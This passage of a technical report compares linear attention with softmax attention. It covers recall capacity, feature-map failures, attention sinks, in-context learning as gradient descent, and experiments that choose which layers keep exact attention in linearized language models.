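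They tested sharpness with associative recall. A text such as "A 2 B 8 C 4 B" lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model has to supply the matching value, here 8. Models trained with softmax attention solved the task perfectly. Models with the elu map, with random features or with a third fixed map called cosFormer got 17% right. As a control, they tried a map that exponentiates each component of the query and key. It failed in its plain form but solved the task when they doubled the components first, which made the weights sharper.

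Monotonicity fails because φ(q)·φ(k) need not rise with q·k. For example, the query (2, −2) has dot products of 2 and 6 with the keys (1, 0) and (0, −3), so softmax gives the second key about 17 times the weight of the first. With the elu map, the similarities are 6.1 and 3.0, so linear attention gives the second key about half the weight of the first.

A model trained from scratch can adapt to such reversals, but an existing model already relies on the softmax order. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues finetuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then replaced its attention and finetuned it again. The original scored 58.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The models converted with fixed feature maps scored between 24.7 and 50.0, with the highest score coming from the sharpened exponential map that had solved associative recall. A model that used a second-order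 series for the exponential scored 58.4. That series starts rising again when attention scores are very negative, but BERT's attention scores mostly stayed in the range where the series is monotonic.

The paper's own solution, Hedgehog, uses a small map for each head that is trained to reproduce the softmax weights. On the grammar data, the gap between Hedgehog's weights and the softmax weights was 0.17 nats, compared with 1.20 to 1.29 for the fixed maps. On sentence pairs from a different dataset, the gap was 0.66 nats, compared with about 2 for the fixed maps.

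On a sharp head, the surrogate's weights would be in the right order but too even, so they would differ greatly from the exact weights. If monotonicity has failed, the order is wrong, and ranking the tokens under both formulas would show this. Sampling noise in random features also scrambles the order, so one run of a surrogate built from them isn't enough to show that monotonicity has failed.

### A memory of fixed size

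Suppose a text lists n key-value pairs, followed by a query for each value in turn. Exact attention puts nearly all the weight on a different token for every query, so the n-by-n table of weights is close to the identity matrix, which has rank n. Linear attention with m features produces a table of rank at most m. By a standard theorem on low-rank approximation, the squared error between such a table and the identity matrix is at least n − m, while the squared entries of the identity matrix sum to n. With 1,024 pairs and 128 features, the error is at least 87.5% of that sum, whatever the feature map.

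In plain linear attention, a memory that is too small and weights that are too even describe the same failure, in which the weight on irrelevant tokens contaminates the retrieved value. *Linear Attention Architectures* calls this interference the central failure that newer designs try to correct.

Interference can be severe without causing wrong answers. For example, a head might store 512 pairs of random keys and values, each a vector of length one with 128 entries. Looking up one key returns the right value plus a mixture of the 511 others, and the mixture is about twice as long as the value itself. Because the mixture points in a random direction, the output's dot product with the right value is still around 1, while its highest dot product with any of 4,096 wrong candidates is typically about 0.65. A layer that picks the candidate with the highest dot product would therefore nearly always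 be right, despite the large output gap.

Experiments agree well with this estimate. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small models on a version of associative recall with many queries per text. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention and the delta rule could both retrieve about one pair for every 32 numbers in the memory table. At that rate, the 16,384 numbers in the example head's table are enough for 512 pairs. Changing the number of parameters or heads at a fixed memory size made little difference. The researchers then trained a single layer with as much memory as one language-model layer on texts with 4,096 pairs. The delta rule retrieved 3,442 of them and plain linear attention 3,018.

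Ordinary training uses little of this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained language models of about 340 million parameters and tested how well they predicted each token in the second copy of a passage, given the correct text up to that point. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly and the delta-rule model 56%. With 4,096 tokens, the delta-rule model's accuracy was close to the 50% it reached without having seen the passage. After finetuning on copying, it reached 99.8% with the same amount of memory, but its accuracy on ordinary text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

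The deficit was concentrated in predictions where a rare token reappeared at least 512 tokens after its first mention and followed the same token as before. On these, the four linear designs had a loss 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than softmax. When the rare token followed a different token, the difference was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats. Repeating some sentences in the training text and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context closed most of this kind of gap, and harmed general prediction less than pure copying did. A larger memory also helps. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) reports that it improves long-context retrieval with the same compute and number of parameters.

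The difference between update rules is larger when existing models are converted. In *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) converted the same softmax models with seven different mechanisms. At 1.7 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet kept 94.2% of the original's average benchmark score, while plain linear attention kept 70.9%. In *The Key to Going Linear*, Kuzina, Whatmough and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2026) came closer to a surrogate comparison, because they froze the original Llama and Qwen models and trained only the replacement's new parameters. Delta-rule updates also gave the best approximation in that test, ahead of gated updates and plain linear attention with a denominator.

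Kuzina and colleagues explain this with a first-order approximation in which softmax removes old content along the direction of each new key. This is plausible because, for a fixed query that gives the newest token weight a, the new softmax output is (1 − a) times the old output plus a times the new value. Old content therefore shrinks a lot for queries that match the new key and hardly at all for others. The delta rule has a similar effect, whereas a gate fades old content regardless of the new key.

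Errors from an overloaded memory are hard to tell apart from errors caused by sharp attention, because a head that retrieves individual items also attends sharply. An experiment can separate the two causes by keeping the scores about equally sharp and varying how many different items the queries retrieve. If every query retrieves the same token, the matrix of attention weights has rank one, and a trained map with few features could reproduce it. If a trained map still leaves a gap from exact attention that grows with the number of items, limited memory is the more likely cause.

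### Different queries with the same weights

Linear attention with a denominator can also give different queries the same attention weights. Suppose the feature map is ReLU, which sets negative components to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling a query doubles all its similarities, but the denominator cancels the factor of two, so the weights don't change. Under softmax, doubling a query with scores of 2, 0 and 0 changes the scores to 4, 0 and 0, which raises the first token's weight from 0.79 to 0.96.

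Han, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Divide*, proved that linear attention gives some different queries the same weights whenever its feature map φ is continuous and produces as many features as the query has components. This is because only the direction of φ(q) affects the weights, and directions have one dimension fewer than queries. Softmax attention gives different queries different weights, provided the keys are varied enough. The proof doesn't cover feature maps that produce more features than the query has components.

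They looked for such collisions in small image classifiers, counting two sets of weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.001. Softmax attention produced almost none, while linear attention produced more than 32 on many images. To measure the harm, they forced collisions on a softmax model by applying a similar map to its queries. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.6% with the ReLU version and to 69.9% with a more drastic one. This modest loss suggests that collisions explain only part of the weakness of linear attention.

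Normalizing by subtraction instead of division removes the problem. InLine attention, which resembles the centred linear surrogate, does this but still reached only 70.0% accuracy. Han and colleagues traced the rest of the difference to nearby parts of the image. Blocking the 49 positions nearest each query cut the softmax model's accuracy to 9.0% and the InLine model's to 20.0%, while blocking 49 random positions barely affected either.

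Language models also seem to need extra components to handle nearby tokens. Kuzina and colleagues add a window of exact attention to recent tokens, and short convolutions, which mix each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a convolution over four tokens gives Gated DeltaNet the local position information that softmax models get from rotating queries and keys. These additions complicate the measurement. The typical DeltaNet layer in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) passes queries, keys and values through convolutions, then rescales each query and key to length one. A surrogate with these steps no longer compares the model's own queries with its own keys, and the rescaling again discards query length.

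Collisions are easy to confuse with the failure on sharp attention. Longer query vectors usually produce sharper softmax weights, so in both cases the gap between exact attention and the surrogate grows with the query's length. Multiplying one query by different factors distinguishes the two. If the surrogate's weights stay exactly the same, its output doesn't depend on the query's length, but if they get sharper and still fall short of the exact weights, the map is just too smooth.

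### Attention sinks

Many trained heads put much of their attention weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. *What Broke & Why* reports a share of 46.7% under ordinary softmax attention and 4.8% when each head has a gate that can scale down its output. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. The first token, called an attention sink, is a harmless place for it if that token's value vector is small. A gate gives the head another way to output almost nothing.

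*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts: a learned constant added to the queries, the first feed-forward network's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these parts still develop sinks, so we can't infer which mechanism produced a sink just from finding one.

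A simple surrogate approximates attention sinks poorly. In a text of 1,000 tokens where every token after the first has the same score, the first token's score must be 6.8 higher for it to get 46.7% of the weight. With the same scores, the centred linear surrogate gives it 0.8%. If the first token's value is close to zero, the exact output is about half the average of the other values, while the surrogate's output is almost the whole average. A head that contributes little would therefore show a large gap between the two outputs.

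Sinks often occur with extreme activations, a few entries in the first token's vector that are far larger than the rest. If these entries lead to long query or key vectors, they also make random-feature approximations noisier.

A head that attends to a sink has a similar weight gap to a head that retrieves an important token, because both put most of their weight on one token. Recomputing the gap without the first token, with both sets of weights rescaled, would distinguish them. Kuzina and colleagues use the same idea to repair the converted model by giving it dedicated sink tokens. However, adding sink tokens doesn't restore recall. *LightTransfer* (2024) reports that replacing every attention layer with one that keeps only sink tokens and a window of recent tokens made the model much worse at handling long contexts.

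### Changing the length of the text

Some linear formulas have no denominator, so the size of their output depends on the number of tokens. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* isolates this effect with a version of its task in which nothing indicates which token is relevant, so the best answer is a plain average. For texts of exactly two tokens, softmax and linear attention both have an error of 0.5. If the length is one, two or three with equal probability, softmax's error falls to 0.39, but linear attention's stays at 0.5 because it has to use one scale for all lengths. Dividing by a sum over all tokens fixes this. Varying the length did not hurt a normalized map based on softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but the map fell further behind softmax on longer texts because it grows too slowly to pick out the relevant token.

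Length changes exact attention too. A lead of 6.8 gives a token 46.7% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 8% among 10,000. If the spread of scores stays the same, attention therefore becomes less sharp as the text grows, and the centred surrogate's gap can shrink. Having to hold more items in memory tends to widen the gap. If the gap stays level, the two effects might be cancelling, or length might make no difference to what the head does on that text. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues found that Hedgehog's weight gap stayed between 0.18 and 0.19 nats from 256 to 4,096 tokens, but they made the longer texts by joining short, unrelated sentences, so distant tokens were of little use to a head.

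Retrieval tests are harder for linear approximations. Haller and colleagues hid a passkey in texts of different lengths and asked their converted 1.7-billion-parameter models to find it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Mechanism | 512 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.4 | 97.8 | 81.8 | 29.8 |
| DeltaNet (no gate) | 98.8 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
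| Gated linear attention | 10.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain linear attention | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Haller and colleagues attribute the collapse to memories that fill up and conclude that further training can't overcome it. Lindqvist and Orvieto's results cast doubt on that as a general claim, because a single layer trained directly on recall could retrieve thousands of items, even with plain linear attention. Another possible cause is the length of the training texts, since Haller and colleagues report distilling on sequences of 512 tokens and the scores start to fall soon after that length.

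Linear layers trained on short texts can still work on longer ones. The model card of *Inkling-975B, 6 layers linearized to Gated DeltaNet (fused checkpoint)* describes a very large open model with six layers converted using sequences of 128 tokens. The converted model's perplexity was 1.9% above the original's both at that length and at 2,048 tokens. But those were the six layers whose removal did the least damage, and average perplexity is a poor measure of retrieval.

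Exact attention may be less reliable than the approximation on inputs longer than those the model was trained on. Lindqvist and Orvieto finetuned their models to copy passages of up to 4,096 tokens. The softmax model was perfect within that range, but its accuracy fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens. The delta-rule model still predicted 62% of the tokens correctly at 16,384. A large gap between the two at such lengths could be due to a failure of either the approximation or exact attention.

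## The view that the gap shows which algorithm a layer runs

If linear attention reproduces the later layers of a trained model almost perfectly but fails on the first, the most ambitious interpretation is that the layers run different algorithms. Linear attention uses the same table for every query, so a layer it can reproduce may be summarizing the text as a whole, much as a regression line summarizes a cloud of points. A layer it can't reproduce may instead be looking up particular tokens.

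Two results support this view. A single layer of linear attention can perform one step of a standard regression algorithm exactly. In one set of small softmax models, the layers thought to run this algorithm were nearly linear.

### One layer, one step of gradient descent

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. In the simplest version, the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and then a new input x, and the model has to predict the matching y.

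One way to fit a linear model Wx to such pairs is to reduce its squared error,

L(W) = ½ Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves W a small distance in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The gradient is Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ, so one step of size η from W = 0 gives W = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ. The prediction for x is then

W x = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

This is also the formula for linear attention without a denominator, with x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the ηyᵢ as values. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves W from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so it predicts 3 for the new input 3. Linear attention computes the scores 3 and 6 and returns 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 3. A second gradient step would bring the prediction to 4.5, closer to the right answer of 6.

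*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, by Johannes von Oswald, Maximilian Schlegel and colleagues, adapts this construction to sequences, where each vector is an input and the next vector is its target. Attention can pair the two only if one token contains both, so an earlier layer has to copy each vector into the following position. Stacking more gradient steps works poorly when tokens can't attend to later ones. In the paper's deeper construction, the extra layers instead multiply the current input by an approximate inverse of Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and one gradient step then gives the least-squares solution. In the example, Σᵢ xᵢ² is 5, so the extra layers would shrink the input from 3 to 0.6. A step of size 1 then predicts (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 0.6 = 6.

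A construction only shows that suitable weights exist. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) went further in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* by proving that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that, under different assumptions, a version of gradient descent that first rescales the inputs is optimal. Theorists like linear attention for such work because its output is a polynomial in its inputs.

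Training also produces these solutions. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer to predict the next vector, its loss converged to that of one gradient step, and its weights had the block pattern of the construction. They could also describe a six-layer linear model almost perfectly with 16 numbers per head instead of 3,200.

### The linearization experiment

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training also makes softmax attention layers, the kind real models use, behave linearly. They used synthetic sequences in which each vector was the previous one multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix, plus some noise. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Each sequence had its own matrix, so a model had to infer it from the vectors it had already received.

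They trained standard softmax transformers, with feed-forward networks and normalization. For one attention layer at a time, they trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the original layer's outputs from the same inputs, minimizing the squared error. Then they replaced the original layer with the linear one, left the rest of the model unchanged and measured the loss on new sequences. They repeated this for vectors of 4, 6, 10, 20, 40 and 60 numbers, with sequences always four times as long as the vectors.

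At the higher dimensions, the model performed almost as well as the original when a linear layer replaced the second layer or a later one. Replacing the first layer hurt performance much more at every dimension. That layer's heads put nearly all their weight on the current or previous position, whatever the vectors contained, which is the copying step the theory requires. In a separate two-layer model, the weights of the trained linear layer also looked very similar to those of the softmax layer it had learned from.

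In this report's terms, the result is a replacement effect for one layer, without retraining. The linear layer received the real model's activations but learned its own query, key and value matrices. The experiment therefore shows whether any linear layer could replace the original, which is easier than matching its outputs with the original queries and keys.

The trend with dimension is hard to interpret because the prompts also got longer, from 16 vectors to 240. Boursier and Boyer proved that softmax attention with fixed weights can become more linear on longer prompts. Training also became much harder at high dimensions. The paper reports each loss relative to the original model's, so if the original was worse at high dimensions, the same absolute increase in loss would look smaller. And a layer that contributed little to the predictions would pass the test whatever it computed. Deleting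 each layer would show how much the predictions depend on it.

### Regression or best match

Von Oswald and colleagues used the result against a rival explanation of in-context learning, the induction head. This is a circuit of two attention layers. The first copies each token's content into the next position, and the second uses those copies to find earlier tokens like the current one and returns what followed them. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and reaches "Marie" again, the circuit predicts "Curie". For sequences of vectors, the prediction is

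Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ₊₁, with weights wᵢ proportional to exp(β sᵢ·sₜ)

where sₜ is the current vector. When β is large, nearly all the weight goes to the best match.

Both explanations require a first layer that copies, so they differ only in what the later layers do. Finding the best match depends on the sharpness of softmax, so a linear layer would do it badly. Since linear layers could replace the later layers at high dimensions, best-match retrieval seems a poor description of them.

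The matching algorithm would also be a poor strategy for this task. The researchers compared the two algorithms directly, each with its best settings, and kept the ratio of sequence length to dimension fixed. As the dimension grew, the error of least squares hardly changed, while the error of the matching algorithm rose because the closest past vector was less similar to the current one. If past vectors pointed in random directions, the closest of 16 in four dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.8 with the current one (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The closest of 240 in 60 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.35. Orthogonal matrices preserve angles, so apart from noise, the vector that followed the match would have the same cosine with the right answer.

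I find this convincing for these sequences, but it doesn't apply to language. Words in text recur exactly, so a perfect match often exists no matter how many dimensions the vectors have.

The two algorithms are also not fully distinct. When β is small, the exponential is nearly linear, and for vectors that average to zero the matching formula becomes approximately (β/n) Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁ (sᵢ·sₜ), where n is the number of past vectors. This is one gradient step of size β/n. Increasing β therefore moves a softmax layer continuously from regression to look-up, and the size of the gap at best indicates where a layer lies between the two.

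### The claim about language models

An earlier paper made a much bolder claim about real language models. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that examples in a prompt act on a model in the same way as finetuning. They started by deleting the softmax and the scaling factor from the attention formula, which leaves what they call "relaxed linear attention". A head's output then splits into two parts:

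output ≈ (W₀ + ΔW) q

W₀ is a matrix built from the question's tokens, and ΔW is the sum of the outer products vᵢkᵢᵀ over the example tokens. Gradient descent also changes a weight matrix by adding outer products, so the paper interprets ΔW as a weight update and the values as a kind of gradient.

This algebra holds for any linear attention layer, including one with random weights. In the regression construction, the values contain the errors yᵢ − Wxᵢ, so adding them lowers a specific loss, but nothing in the relaxed formula ensures that adding the values lowers any loss. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex than the relaxed version, but they don't report the output gap between the relaxed formula and the heads of the models they studied.

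Their evidence is behavioural. They gave two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, up to 32 examples from each of six classification datasets. Then they finetuned copies of the models on the same examples, one at a time in the same order, changing only the key and value matrices. Of the answers that finetuning corrected, in-context learning also got an average of 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosines of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with near zero for random changes.

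The agreement on answers is limited evidence that in-context learning and finetuning work the same way. In-context learning answered about 76% of all questions correctly, so a high overlap with finetuning would be likely even if the two worked differently. The questions that finetuning corrected may have been harder than average, which would make 76% too high a baseline. The two methods also differed greatly in overall performance. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt.

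### Tests on pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguished the claim that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent, which the constructions prove, from the claim that models trained on ordinary text actually do so. Earlier work had tended to merge the two. Training a model solely on regression problems supports only the first claim.

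Critics pointed out that, at the vector length used in LLaMa-7B, an open language model, the constructions require key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weak, because rotating the coordinate system would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. Critics also asked how a model could divide its step size by the number of examples. Softmax attention can do this easily when its weights are nearly even, because its denominator then divides by the number of tokens.

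The experiments by Shen and colleagues are harder to dismiss. Gradient descent on all examples at once gives the same result whatever their order. But when they gave LLaMa-7B eight examples from a news dataset in ten different orders, its predictions varied substantially. Predictions from variants of gradient descent that can depend on order varied much less. They also finetuned the model on the same examples, changing either all its weights or the value matrix of one layer. The ten most probable next tokens were more similar between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between a prompt and a finetuned model.

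The finetuning in these experiments made 200 passes over the examples, far more training than the few small steps that a stack of attention layers could take. Sensitivity to order also doesn't rule out linear layers. In a stack of them, each example's representation depends on the examples before it, so changing the order can change the answer.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) identified a flaw in the main similarity score used by Dai and colleagues. The calculation rescaled the attention outputs to length one before subtracting them, so part of the original output remained in both differences. Two unrelated random changes could then have a cosine of 0.25 if each was about 1.7 times as long as the original output. Without the rescaling, the average similarity for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

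The stronger evidence against this view came from testing a model with random weights, which can't learn from examples. Across five datasets, the corrected similarity of attention outputs averaged 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. A corrected score for attention weights was higher for the trained model (0.22 versus 0.15), but most of that difference came from one dataset.

Deutch and colleagues also objected that the change at a layer during in-context learning depends only on earlier layers, while ordinary finetuning sends error signals back from later ones. They tried a variant of finetuning in which each layer learns from its own prediction of the next token. This raised the average similarity of outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and of attention weights from 0.27 to 0.34, but both are still low.

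None of this refutes the linearization experiment, because "gradient descent" means different things in the two lines of work. Dai and colleagues meant finetuning the language model's own weights, whereas von Oswald and colleagues meant fitting a small linear model that exists only in the activations. The critics found little support for finetuning, but the small linear model remains possible because they didn't test for it directly in every layer.

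### Softmax attention as gradient descent

A large gap doesn't rule out gradient descent either. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied a classification task in which each point on a sphere belongs to the class of the nearest of five hidden directions. The prompt contains 100 labelled points and one unlabelled point x. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step on the standard classification loss adds (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) to the class scores, where yᵢ marks the label of point i. Linear attention can compute this step, as it can in regression.

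Replacing the dot product with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖² / 2σ²), still gives a step of gradient descent, but for a model that is linear in infinitely many features of x. The kernel shrinks as two points move apart. For points on a unit sphere, it equals a constant times exp(xᵢ·x/σ²), which is the numerator of a softmax weight. The softmax denominator acts as a step size that adapts to the prompt, making the step smaller when many examples lie close to x. The model learns the width σ in training, however, and uses the same width for every prompt.

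Trained one-layer softmax models closely matched this algorithm on individual prompts, with only two fitted numbers. Dragutinović and colleagues then tested separately the two advantages over linear attention, a well-chosen width and an adaptive step size. With only the well-chosen width, accuracy was about as good as that of full softmax attention, though the predictions were less confident. An adaptive step size with a fixed, unsuitable width gave little improvement. Linear attention did worst on small, densely populated classes, because many moderately close points of another class could together outweigh the nearest ones.

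For this task, softmax and linear layers both perform gradient descent but give different answers, so a layer with a large gap may just be using a narrow kernel. Suppose two examples have cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 with x. At σ = 1, the closer example gets 1.5 times the other's weight, which is close to plain averaging. At σ = 0.3, it gets 85 times the weight, which most people would call look-up.

Training also produced two different strategies on the same task. Most models gave weight to the examples most like x and copied their labels, but some gave weight to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. A single number for the size of the gap would probably not distinguish the two strategies.

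### What a small gap leaves open

It is hard to infer an algorithm from a small gap, partly because regression and look-up can be the same calculation. For example, a linear model might start with weights of zero and be trained on the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with any outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃. After one gradient step of size 1, it returns exactly y₂ for the input (0, 1, 0). Linear attention can do this calculation, which is both a regression step and the retrieval of a stored item. Which description is more natural depends only on how the keys (here, the three inputs) relate to each other, and the gap doesn't measure that.

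A control experiment by von Oswald and colleagues provides another counterexample. They trained linear attention models on sequences that all shared one matrix, so the models could store the matrix in their weights and did not need to infer it from each sequence. A single layer did far better than one gradient step, and the researchers found no evidence of gradient descent in its weights. Changing only the training data had changed the algorithm, but linear attention still reproduces the layer perfectly because the layer is linear.

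An untrained softmax model should have a small gap too. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the vectors have 768 entries and the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the entries of the normalized inputs are roughly independent, the scores start with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Attention is then close to uniform, so the centred linear surrogate is quite accurate. A small gap in a trained layer is therefore interesting only if it differs from that layer's gap before training. The finetuning claim failed against the same kind of baseline.

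When the feature map is trained, a close fit has another possible explanation. In *Ghost in the Kernel*, Liu and Zhou (2026) analysed linear transformers as functions of a query and of the distribution that the context comes from. They observed that in large language models, the product of the query and key matrices has eigenvalues that fall off quickly, and proved that this helps linear transformers mimic softmax attention. Fast decay means that only a few directions have much effect on the scores. Reproducing all terms of the exponential up to the fourth order takes about 814,000 features for keys with 64 effective dimensions, but only 70 for keys with four. A trained surrogate could therefore fit a head well because its scores vary in few directions, whatever the head computes from them.

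The case that the synthetic models perform regression is good mainly because it doesn't depend on linearization alone. Transformers with three and seven layers had almost the same error at each position as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for its own performance rather than to imitate the models. Linear readouts could also recover the rescaled inputs that the algorithm needs, more accurately at later layers.

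The most telling evidence is a mistake that the trained models made. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. A model that pairs every vector with the next one will also pair y₁ with x₂, although the two are unrelated. When least squares is fitted to this mixture of real and false pairs, its error first rises as examples accumulate and then falls. The transformers' errors followed a similar curve, which few other algorithms would produce.

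There is no comparable evidence for language models. None of these papers repeats the linearization experiment on a model trained on text, and von Oswald and colleagues say that their findings need more work outside the controlled setting. The closest substitute comes from converting large models to linear attention, but the trained feature maps and gates used there are much more flexible than a plain linear layer, so a good fit is weaker evidence about the original model.

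A more informative test would use inputs on which the algorithms disagree. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, completed regression predicts 6, while the best match returns 4. Inside a language model, researchers could gradually lengthen a layer's query vector and record the output. The output of a linear formula without a denominator grows in proportion to the query's length, whereas the output of softmax attention eventually levels off at the value of the highest-scoring token. If the output has levelled off at the query lengths that occur in real text, the layer is selecting tokens.

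## The view that the gap locates exact look-up

A linear formula should be a poor approximation of a layer that selects individual tokens. If so, large gaps could identify the layers and heads that retrieve specific items from the text, such as a phone number mentioned several pages earlier. The other layers and heads would do work for which a fixed-size summary is enough.

The gap can locate exact look-up only if heads that look things up are hard to approximate and heads that do other work are easy to approximate. If all heads were equally hard to approximate, a large gap would be poor evidence of look-up.

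### Retrieval heads and their helpers

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced the term retrieval head for an attention head that finds and copies information from far back in the text. The usual test hides a short sentence, called the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies into the answer. Models made by further training a base model use the same retrieval heads as the base. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that find information for the model to paraphrase or reason about.

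According to *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025), look-up usually takes at least two heads. A gather head condenses each segment of the text into the segment's last token. In a list with one key-value pair per line, the vector at each line break then contains both the key and its value. In a later layer, an aggregate head compares the question with these summaries and copies from the best match. In Llama-3.1-8B, an important pair of such heads is in layers 16 and 17. Given a list of 20 pairs, the model answered 85.6% of questions correctly. Disabling the gather head lowered this to 76%, and disabling the aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

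The same researchers then ran an experiment that comes close to a direct test of the view. For each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a state-space layer, which has a fixed-size memory like linear attention, to reproduce that layer's output from the original model's activations. The model assembled from these state-space layers scored 64% on tests of factual knowledge, against 69% for the original. But it scored only 33% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where the original scored 67% and guessing gives 25%. MMLU requires the model to find the letter next to the right answer, which is a small look-up.

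Next, they put back one original layer at a time, without retraining. Most layers made little difference or lowered the score, but layer 17 raised it from 33% to 50%. Putting back only the main aggregate head in that layer raised the score to 44%, and a second aggregate head accounted for the rest of the gain.

This supports the view, because the layer that most needed exact attention contained known look-up heads. But restoring exact attention in layer 16, which contains the gather head, brought little benefit. Gathering mostly mixes neighbouring tokens, so a fixed-size memory may handle it well enough. The experiment used only one benchmark, which depends on look-up, so it couldn't reveal layers that need exact attention for some other reason.

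### Restoring one layer at a time

Li and colleagues ran the most thorough version of this experiment on two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (36 layers). They converted every layer to gated DeltaNet and trained the result in two stages. In the first, on 100 million tokens, the linear layers learned to match the original's hidden states, the vectors that leave each attention step. In the second, on 600 million tokens, the whole model learned to match the original's next-token probabilities. To score each layer, they restored exact attention in that layer alone, repeated both stages, and measured how far the model's predictions still diverged from the original's, using ordinary text throughout. The final hybrid model kept exact attention in the layers that brought the predictions closest to the original's and used linear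 attention everywhere else.

Recall depended heavily on the number of exact layers. On RULER, a benchmark of recall from long texts, the original Llama and Qwen models scored 0.893 and 0.917, and the all-linear copies scored 0.043 and 0.124. With an eighth of the layers exact, the scores were 0.573 and 0.662, and with half of them exact, they were 0.862 and 0.906. Scores on commonsense questions hardly changed, and a single exact layer was enough to bring them close to those of the original models.

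So exact attention seems to contribute mainly to recall, as the view requires. But the commonsense tests are short and may not depend much on attention. Li and colleagues also built a model whose attention reached back only 16 tokens, and it still did well on these tests. Tasks that combine information from a whole document in ways other than recall could also depend on exact attention, and the commonsense tests would not show it.

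With a quarter of the layers exact, the choice of layers had a large effect on RULER scores:

| Method of choosing the exact layers | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction divergence, restoring layers to a linear model | 0.754 | 0.863 |
| Prediction divergence, converting layers of an exact model | 0.495 | 0.826 |
| Loss of key-value look-up when a layer is bypassed | 0.605 | 0.754 |
| Even spacing | 0.461 | 0.690 |
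| Hidden-state error, restoring layers to a linear model | 0.419 | 0.541 |

The bottom row is evidence against using the output gap to find look-up layers. The hidden-state error is the squared difference between the two models' attention outputs, so it is closely related to the output gap. Choosing layers by this error gave worse recall than spacing them evenly, which uses no information about the model. The error ranked the last five layers of Qwen and the last four layers of Llama highest. A large error in a layer's output need not change the predictions much. The successful ranking was based on a replacement effect measured at the end of the model.

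Choosing the exact-attention layers by prediction divergence also produced a hybrid that worked on texts far longer than those in RULER. The Qwen hybrid with exact attention in a quarter of its layers found a single needle 99.4% of the time in texts of 65,536 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, it succeeded 68.4% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the original model.

The best layers tended to be adjacent. On Qwen, they clustered around layers 3 to 5, 19 to 22 and 31 to 33 (counting from zero). When the researchers added a penalty for choosing neighbouring layers, the RULER score fell from 0.871 to between 0.824 and 0.851. Neighbouring layers may depend on each other, as gather and aggregate heads do, though nobody checked whether these layers contain such heads.

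### Needed for look-up, but easy to approximate

The third row of the table shows the results of a more direct search for look-up layers. Li and colleagues bypassed each layer of the original model and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a synthetic dictionary. If the layers that need exact attention were the look-up layers, this method should have picked nearly the same ones as prediction divergence. On Qwen, each method picked nine layers, and only four were the same. Two random sets of nine would share about two.

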